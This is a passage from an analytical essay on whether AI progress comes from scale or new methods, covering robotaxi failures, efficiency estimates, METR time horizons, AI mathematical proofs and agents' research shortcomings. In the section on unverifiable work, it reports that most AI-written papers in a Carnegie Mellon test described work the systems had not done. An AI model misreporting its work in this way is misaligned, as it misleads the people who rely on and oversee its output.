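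School buses look much alike, and they stop with flashing lights on every school day. If Waymo's cars still pass stopped buses after an update meant to prevent it, a lack of examples is probably not the main reason. But we don't know how many buses the cars stopped for correctly. Twenty violations in 2,000 encounters would suggest a serious gap in the cars' abilities, while 20 in 2 million would be rare errors that more training might remove.

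Every argument from the freeway incidents is weakened because Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed in the spring, when thirteen incidents occurred, or in the autumn, when eleven did. The incidents also come in clusters, as would happen if one confusing layout led several cars running the same software to make the same mistake. All thirteen spring incidents fell on three dates. The number of separate closures that cars entered by mistake is therefore a better measure than the number of cars that entered them.

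The recurrences make a deeper gap more likely than it seemed in April, and the school buses add to that. They don't establish one. Waymo could settle much of the question with data that it probably has:

- **Failures per closure.** Waymo could publish the share of closures that its cars entered before and after each update. By the rule above, 30,000 separate closures without a failure would show that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.
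- **Closures that the update did not cover.** Waymo could run the June software through simulations of the autumn closures, then swap cones for barrels or change some other detail that shouldn't matter.
- **What a car does once it is inside.** A car that enters by mistake but soon slows and leaves has missed a cue. One that carries on past workers has probably missed the meaning as well.

### Permits, cost, maps and remote help

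Legal limits also affect the mileage totals. California still requires a safety monitor in Tesla's Bay Area robotaxis, although Tesla runs the same kind of service without one in Texas and Florida. Tesla's driverless total excludes the Bay Area miles because of permit rules, so their absence is not evidence that the software drives worse there.

Cost also limits where the cars go. Karpathy told Patel that Waymo had few cars because they were not yet economical, given the cost of the vehicles, their upkeep and related expenses. He thinks Tesla's approach will scale better. Tesla priced its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, at $29,990, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*. But a cheap car doesn't guarantee a useful service. A Reuters reporter in Dallas spent nearly two hours on a Tesla robotaxi trip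 that usually takes 20 minutes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance, a limit that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). Mapping another city takes money and time but no new idea, so this limit is mostly a problem for anyone who wants Level 5. Maps are least useful at a closure, because the road no longer matches them. The Phoenix roadworks in April were planned, so a reliable feed of planned closures from road agencies might have kept the cars out without any improvement in how their software interprets the road. But such a feed would not help with a lane that police close after a crash.

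Remote assistance makes it harder to judge how much of the driving a car does itself. When a Waymo meets something unusual, it can ask a person for more information about the scene while the software keeps driving. Tesla also lets remote staff drive the car themselves. In July 2025 one of them drove a robotaxi over a curb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system.

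A company can treat help from remote staff as a running cost, which falls if each worker can look after more cars. But this help makes a crash record harder to interpret, because the record reflects both the software and the staff. If people resolve most of the strange scenes, a car could have very few crashes even though its software lacks the concepts those scenes require. The number of requests for help per thousand miles, sorted by type of scene, would show whether the need for help is shrinking. Even a large remote staff can't prevent every failure in strange scenes, since nothing prompts a car to request help with a construction zone it hasn't recognized.

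## How much of AI's progress came from compute and how much from new methods

Over the past decade, AI models grew larger and more capable, while developers also improved their methods. People who expect scale to be enough cite this decade as evidence. If most of the gains came from better methods, scale alone doesn't explain even the progress so far.

### How to measure a better method

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls over time. If one model reaches a test score with 10^24 operations, and a model from the following year reaches it with a quarter of that, efficiency has grown fourfold in a year. Multiplying this gain by the growth in compute gives the growth in *effective compute*, the amount the old methods would have needed to match the new model.

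The simplest way to estimate how fast methods improve is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. Usually only a few models qualify, so the slope can be implausibly steep. Epoch AI's Anson Ho mentions one estimate of 30,000 times a year. Another way is to fit a statistical model of ability, compute and time to many AI models at once, which uses more data but needs more assumptions. Ho says one of his papers assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. He says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than the paper estimated. At a ninth of the growth rate, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of about 13%.

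Efficiency estimates compare how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same score, so they only work for scores that both can reach. If a new method does something the old one could not do with any amount of compute, no ratio can be calculated and the estimate leaves out the gain. Efficiency figures are therefore worst at measuring the kind of advance needed to overcome a qualitative bottleneck.

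### From 3 times a year to 60

The standard historical figure of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found about 6 times a year. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. Each model gets an ability and each test a difficulty, much like chess ratings. They then assume that:

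C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's ability and F its training compute. The slope k is how much ability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

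e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate's weak point is k, which is based on four models per generation. Using Llama 2 alone would give 4 times a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20. The full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gives a central figure of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis for models from 2023 to 2025, and draws a line through the models that reached a given ability with the least compute so far. The estimate includes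 the training that follows pretraining.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive this result. Many people believe their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes any efficient later model look like an enormous advance. The commenter expected that without these two models, the figure would fall close to earlier estimates. For example, DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. That elevenfold gap reflects both progress and Llama's inefficiency.

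The catch-up figure is useful for predicting how soon a rival can copy an ability, but it is the wrong figure for explaining how the leading models got better. Ho's best guess for the leading models is about 10 times a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho was involved in all three estimates (the 3, the 6 and the 10), so they aren't independent checks on one another. But he also gives a comparison that needs few assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to 2 to 5 times a year.

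### Splitting the credit

Compute and efficiency multiply, so the natural way to divide the credit is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose efficiency grows 6 times a year and training compute 4 times, roughly its long-run pace. Effective compute then grows 24 times, and the share that comes from methods is:

ln 6 / (ln 6 + ln 4) = 1.79 / 3.18 ≈ 56%

The estimate that training compute grows 4 times a year is probably too high now. No developer publishes a current growth rate, but Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). That limit includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 operations in 2022, so a model at the limit would have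 used about 170 times as much four and a half years later. At that growth rate, about 3 times a year, the share of progress from methods rises to 62%.

| Efficiency gain per year | Share from methods if compute grows 4 times | If it grows 3 times | If it grows 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 44% | 50% | 61% |
| 6 times | 56% | 62% | 72% |
| 10 times | 62% | 68% | 77% |

The 3 is only a rough replacement. Growth may have been slower, because many of the Claude models were well below the ceiling and Chinchilla was not the largest model of its day. On the other hand, Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. Over shorter periods, the share from methods can be higher still. Ho wrote in February 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year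 without much growth in training compute, which would mean that nearly all of that year's improvement came from methods. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share from algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80%.

The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to an OpenAI proposal that labs limit their own pace of development. The post is by Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed most to the growth in abilities in recent years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Kaplan is in a good position to know, but Anthropic gave no compute figure for any of its models, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

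The low end of Ho and colleagues' range would mean that methods contributed nothing. That is very hard to believe, because gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used the same amount of compute but have different abilities. Scaling alone therefore doesn't explain past progress, although the exact split between compute and methods remains uncertain.

### Finding better methods takes compute

Compute and methods are not fully separate causes of progress, because researchers find better methods by training models to test their ideas. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so in their forecast a slowdown in compute would slow progress in methods too. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning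 all use so much of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The blogger thezvi gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for the speedup, and its best guess was that AI itself was doing much of the research. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

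METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is under half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. His formula makes progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI and compute means the company's research compute. If labor and compute grow at the same rate, labor supplies 55% of the growth in progress, and AI's share is 80% of that 55%, or 44%.

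If Tadepalli is right, some of the progress that looks like better methods came from more compute, spent on experiments instead of the final training run. Counting only training compute would then understate how much scale contributed. This still wouldn't show that larger versions of the old models would have done as well, because researchers ran the experiments to find better ones.

### Two large changes and many small ones

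GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's rate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but he finds the two models too similar in design to explain such a difference.

One explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Ho discusses at length. Their experiments produced the earlier comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was equivalent to 6.3 times the compute in runs of 10^15 operations, and it grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, it would reach about 14,000 times at 10^23 operations. Extending the paper's full curves to the same point gives over 20,000 times.

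Most of that gain comes from the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. Both changes help more as models grow. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined added little, and their value did not depend on scale. This would mean much of the efficiency growth that earlier studies measured came from using a few ideas at ever larger scales rather than from a steady supply of new ones.

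The evidence for this is limited at large scales. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTM, so the figure for 10^23 is a long extrapolation. They also left out most gains from better data and later stages of training. Their result is equivalent to 2.23 times a year, well below Ho's guess of 10.

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he separates changes to the core learning algorithm, such as a new architecture, from other kinds of gain. He counts the Transformer as a huge improvement but thinks the 2022 change corrected a mistake. In his view, developers already knew they had to get a network's settings right and, with this one exception, had always kept them close to the best values. If Byrnes is right, only the Transformer was a new idea, and developers could have made the 2022 change at any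 time by measuring more carefully.

Gains that grow with scale also make it harder to divide the credit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and the next with 3 × 10^25, using new methods. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the second model, so effective compute has grown tenfold. But when the company tries the new methods at the old scale, they are worth only 2.5 times the compute. The tenfold growth then has three parts:

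| Source | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3 | 48% |
| New methods at the old scale | 2.5 | 40% |
| New methods working better at the new scale | 1.33 | 12% |

The usual calculation credits the last 12% to new methods, although it required both compute and new methods. Davidson expects the resulting error to be small when companies compare methods every few months. It could be very large over the decade between the LSTM and current models.

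Better data is the other main explanation for the fast efficiency growth, and Ho thinks it accounts for most of the gains that look algorithmic. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite the text and generate examples aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Companies also spend billions of dollars on better data. Ho isn't fully convinced, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

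These gains count as "methods" in the decomposition above, but getting better examples mostly takes money and engineering. Under the definitions used here, getting them removes a quantitative bottleneck.

### Reasoning models and the acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of many tests has risen 90% faster since April of that year. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, began growing 40% faster in October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the conclusions hold for four ways of preparing the data. Ho and colleagues also found that progress had nearly doubled in speed, but in artificial data with no acceleration, their method reported one 38% of the time on average.

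The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The timing does not match exactly, because OpenAI released the first, o1, only in September 2024. But every model that set a new record in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

Kaplan's figures help separate this kind of training from ordinary scaling. They include pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, and a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

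| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

With better pretraining, GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and o3 gained more, 15.5 and 22 points, with almost no change in pretraining loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

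On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 at its highest setting scores 0.51 above GPT-4o. Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much more training compute would produce the same gain. With their average value of 0.168 for k, which relates the score to the logarithm of training compute, the answer is about 21 times as much, or between 13 and 70 times, depending on which generation of Llama is used to estimate k. Some of the gain comes from letting the model think longer when it answers, which training compute doesn't include.

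The method behind o1 was still missing for anyone forecasting in 2023, as Patel's Skeptic had said, but forecasters since o1 can treat it as something to scale. OpenAI introduced the method nine months after Patel's essay, so a missing idea doesn't have to mean a long delay.

The acceleration may partly be a one-time gain. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can multiply it fifty times and raise the total by only about half. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. The new stage would then stop producing large gains in ability for little added compute, and further gains would take as much compute as they did before the acceleration.

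Progress in pretraining has since picked up again. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2. METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Models' abilities have not accelerated to match, and researchers disagree on why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders also can't tell what caused particular jumps in ability. Anthropic attributed the gains of its Mythos Preview model to human research that it would not describe, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that more training compute was probably another cause.

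### Whose case small improvements help

Ten improvements of 20% each multiply to a gain of about 6 times. A year of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate could therefore come from changes that nobody would call a breakthrough, such as cleaner data and better settings. Such changes count against the claim that compute alone is enough. But they support Brockman's version of the strong view, which allows for refinement, because a company can plan and fund this work much as it does computer purchases.

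The record also includes at least two changes that are hard to describe as refinement, and extending the older curves would not have predicted either. By the extrapolation above, an LSTM would have needed about 2 × 10^27 operations to match a Transformer trained with 10^23. That is 20,000 times as much compute, and twenty times the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models. When reasoning training appeared, it improved results as much as perhaps 20 times the compute would have, and within months the gain was larger.

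Two such changes in seven years, in 2017 and 2024, fit Hassabis's expectation of one or two more ideas better than they fit an expectation of none, but they don't show that general AI needs another one. Small improvements arrive steadily enough to extrapolate for a few years, but forecasters looking a decade ahead have to allow for another large change.

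## Whether the named gaps are closing

Forecasters need to allow for another large change in method mainly if known methods fail to improve some necessary ability. Bouchard argued in November 2025 that language models had made no progress on any of six basic research problems. Results from the following year contradict this for planning and generalization, at least where a computer can check the answer. Bouchard may still be right about continual learning.

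Developers change their methods and their compute at the same time and disclose little about either, so outsiders can usually see only whether a given kind of failure keeps getting rarer from one model to the next. Even if it does, the cause could be a new idea the developer hasn't announced rather than more scale.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best evidence on planning is METR's time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to attempt each task and uses their average successful time as its length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In plain notation the curve is:

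P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months.

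The trend is more certain than any single figure. For the January version of the test, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

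METR's long tasks require planning because METR excludes work that is easy to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, count as one-hour tasks, not as a single 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

By this rule, one of Anthropic's demonstrations is less impressive than its length suggests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 spent eight days building a working operating system from an empty folder, using over 1,000 subagents (copies of the model, each doing part of the job). Much of that work splits easily into separate tasks. But the model also had to divide the project into drivers, file storage, a login screen and so on, which is the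 hierarchical planning Bouchard thought was missing.

The planning gap is shrinking quickly for software with a clear specification. We would have reason to suspect that it can't shrink past some point if the length of tasks AI can complete stopped growing for tasks that can't be split, while scores on short tasks kept improving.

### Why half the time is not reliability

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart of 50% success does not address reliability at all. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures make s about 0.58, and extending the curve gives the last three rows below.

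| Chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The 99% horizon in the bottom row is a long extrapolation. METR does not publish one because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher reliability levels. If every horizon doubled every four months, the 80% horizon would reach 4 hours 49 minutes in about 14 months, and the 99% horizon would reach it in just under four years. Reliability would then be a quantitative bottleneck, but it would be slow to remove.

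A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always solves with tasks that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. The tasks that a model always fails are the better place to look for a missing idea, so it would be useful to report how many of them the next model solves.

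### From test tasks to a day's work

METR's tasks are also less messy than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR itself lists these differences.

OpenAI has measured something closer to ordinary work, the research tasks its own staff give to AI agents. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Judging by how much lower success is on the longer tasks, the gain on the shorter ones is about what we would expect if they had become three to five times shorter. This implies that the length of task agents can handle doubles every three to five months, close to METR's pace. But part of the gain may come from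 changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. He calculates that agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

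Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while an expert who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Correcting fully for this would still leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam's point about growth matters more to the question of bottlenecks. If the 50% horizon doubles every few months in real work while the 80% horizon barely moves, then, contrary to METR's expectation, reliability is not simply following with a delay. Four months of data from one company can't settle this, but another year of similar figures probably could.

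### New ideas in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had confirmed it with several independent checking programs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

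Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. In a letter that Zvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then picked the harder setting in which to try the same thing. From there, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

His example concerns an older argument by Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a related but easier setting. The argument uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times a zero is repeated, and it is hard to find anything like that among the whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long, which Alpöge thought would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

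Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes carrying Stepanov's argument into a distant area, which sounds like such a connection. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, by combining many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to put together. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the ideas in the new proof look completely different at first glance. Nobody can yet count the proof's new concepts, because no person, including Alpöge, understands all of it.

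A second result concerns how fast a computer can multiply matrices. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) the textbook way takes about n^3 operations. The answer has n^2 entries, so the exponent can't be below 2. Over decades, researchers had lowered it to about 2.37, and many expected it to reach 2. In October, OpenAI's internal model found methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. OpenAI argued in a November paper that no method can do better, and published a Lean version of the proof for methods that use no division. According to the paper, as iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains, any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, five times the number of entries in the answer.

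The November proof works by contradiction. It starts from a different problem, checking several separate lists for repeated entries, which a network can do by sorting each list and comparing neighboring entries. An exponent below 9/4 would let many such networks share so much work that the combined network would be smaller than any network that can check all the lists. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 9/4 than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

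Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT then noticed what may be a second major result in the paper. By their analysis, one step of the argument shows that checking a list for repeats takes more than a fixed number of logic gates per entry, a kind of result researchers had sought since the early 1970s. The Lean version does not fully cover this step, so specialists still have to check it. OpenAI had not announced the result. Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

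OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, so these successes were not isolated. AI's supposed inability to produce new ideas is no longer a gap in mathematics. Yuan Cao doubts that a language model can invent anything truly new, but he would now have to argue from other fields or claim that people such as Alpöge supplied the decisive step. That claim is hard to defend for the later part of the Riemann proof.

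Other fields have shown less progress so far. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For November's GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still named only ideas that came from people.

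### Puzzles that resist memorizing

These proofs may not show that models generalize, because mathematics is so well suited to training. The ARC-AGI tests are a better check, because their designers try to make memorized answers useless. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-6 Astra scores 95% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 90%, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

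On the newer ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored over eight times as high as OpenAI's previous best model, and a richer set of tools removed almost all of its remaining failures. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models make no progress on unfamiliar problems.

The scores are weaker evidence that generalization is solved. A developer can write thousands of puzzles in the style of a test and train a model on them, much as developers once corrected the Monty Hall answers one by one. The most informative score is an existing model's score on a new version of the test, before any developer has seen it. If models that score near 100% on the old version keep scoring near zero on the next, developers are solving the tests one at a time and the gap remains. Rising first scores on successive versions would mean the gap is closing.

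### Work that nobody can check automatically

Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own research, using the standard it expects of its employees. In results from November 2026, no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings.

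METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the most detailed study of how agents fail at such research. The researchers gave agents six days, computing power and thousands of dollars of model use to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims on the first day and never changed course.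 In their own reviews, they identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, and responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with over half the model budget unspent.

This study can't give a failure rate because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the results. In a larger test at Carnegie Mellon University, nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. Inc. Russia reports that 114 of the 135 papers they produced failed checks of scientific integrity, most often because they described work that the system had not done. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, compared with six from OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none from six of the other systems. These results suggest rapid improvement, but they are uncertain because Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds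 of the time.

Errors are also becoming harder to spot. In June 2026, the best model met every requirement on just 3% of the multi-week office projects in a benchmark, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by combining several sources. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He writes that its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

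One plausible reason judgment lags is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can check code or a proof but not the choice of a research question. Epoch AI gives this as the reason the acceleration since 2024 is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can use a model as the grader instead, but a grader that is worse than people at judging arguments will often reward the wrong thing. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

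Models' judgment is improving, but less clearly than their performance on tasks a computer can check. In one METR experiment, models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the project's maintainer considered about 70% of the AI ideas usable in principle, though many were not very original. A computer can check results on this task by timing the training, so the improvement may not carry over to choosing a research question.

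Epoch AI's test would be the most useful one to repeat. If time horizons grow another tenfold and models still don't meet its standard on any task, training on checkable answers probably doesn't teach judgment, and developers will need another source of reward.

### Learning after release

A language model's weights are frozen at release, so it starts every conversation in the same state. Developers could keep training it on each day's work, but this would damage old skills (a problem called catastrophic forgetting) because the same weights serve many purposes.

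A network with two weights can show how training on a new example makes a network get an old one wrong. Suppose its output for inputs (x, y) is a × x + b × y, and earlier training has set both a and b to 1. For the inputs (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. Engineers then train it only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Because y is 0, b doesn't affect the output, so training changes only a, from 1 to 3. The network now gets the new example right but gives 4 for the old inputs. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would satisfy both examples, but training finds that solution only if the training data still includes the old example.

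Engineers can avoid much of the damage by mixing old training material with new. This is a reasonable way to produce an updated model every few months, but it takes a lot of computation to teach the model a single fact, such as that a client pays in euros. It would also require a separate set of weights for every customer whose information has to stay private.

Developers instead put the information a model needs into its context, the text it can take in at once. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 can each take in about a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. An office worker who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would fill that in 25 working days. After that, the agent has to decide what to keep in its notes, which takes the kind of judgment that models lack. Cost is a smaller problem. OpenAI charges $10 for a model to read a million tokens the first time and $1 to reread them from storage,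 so an agent that takes 1,000 steps with a full context costs about $1,000 in reading alone. Those prices are likely to fall with ordinary engineering.

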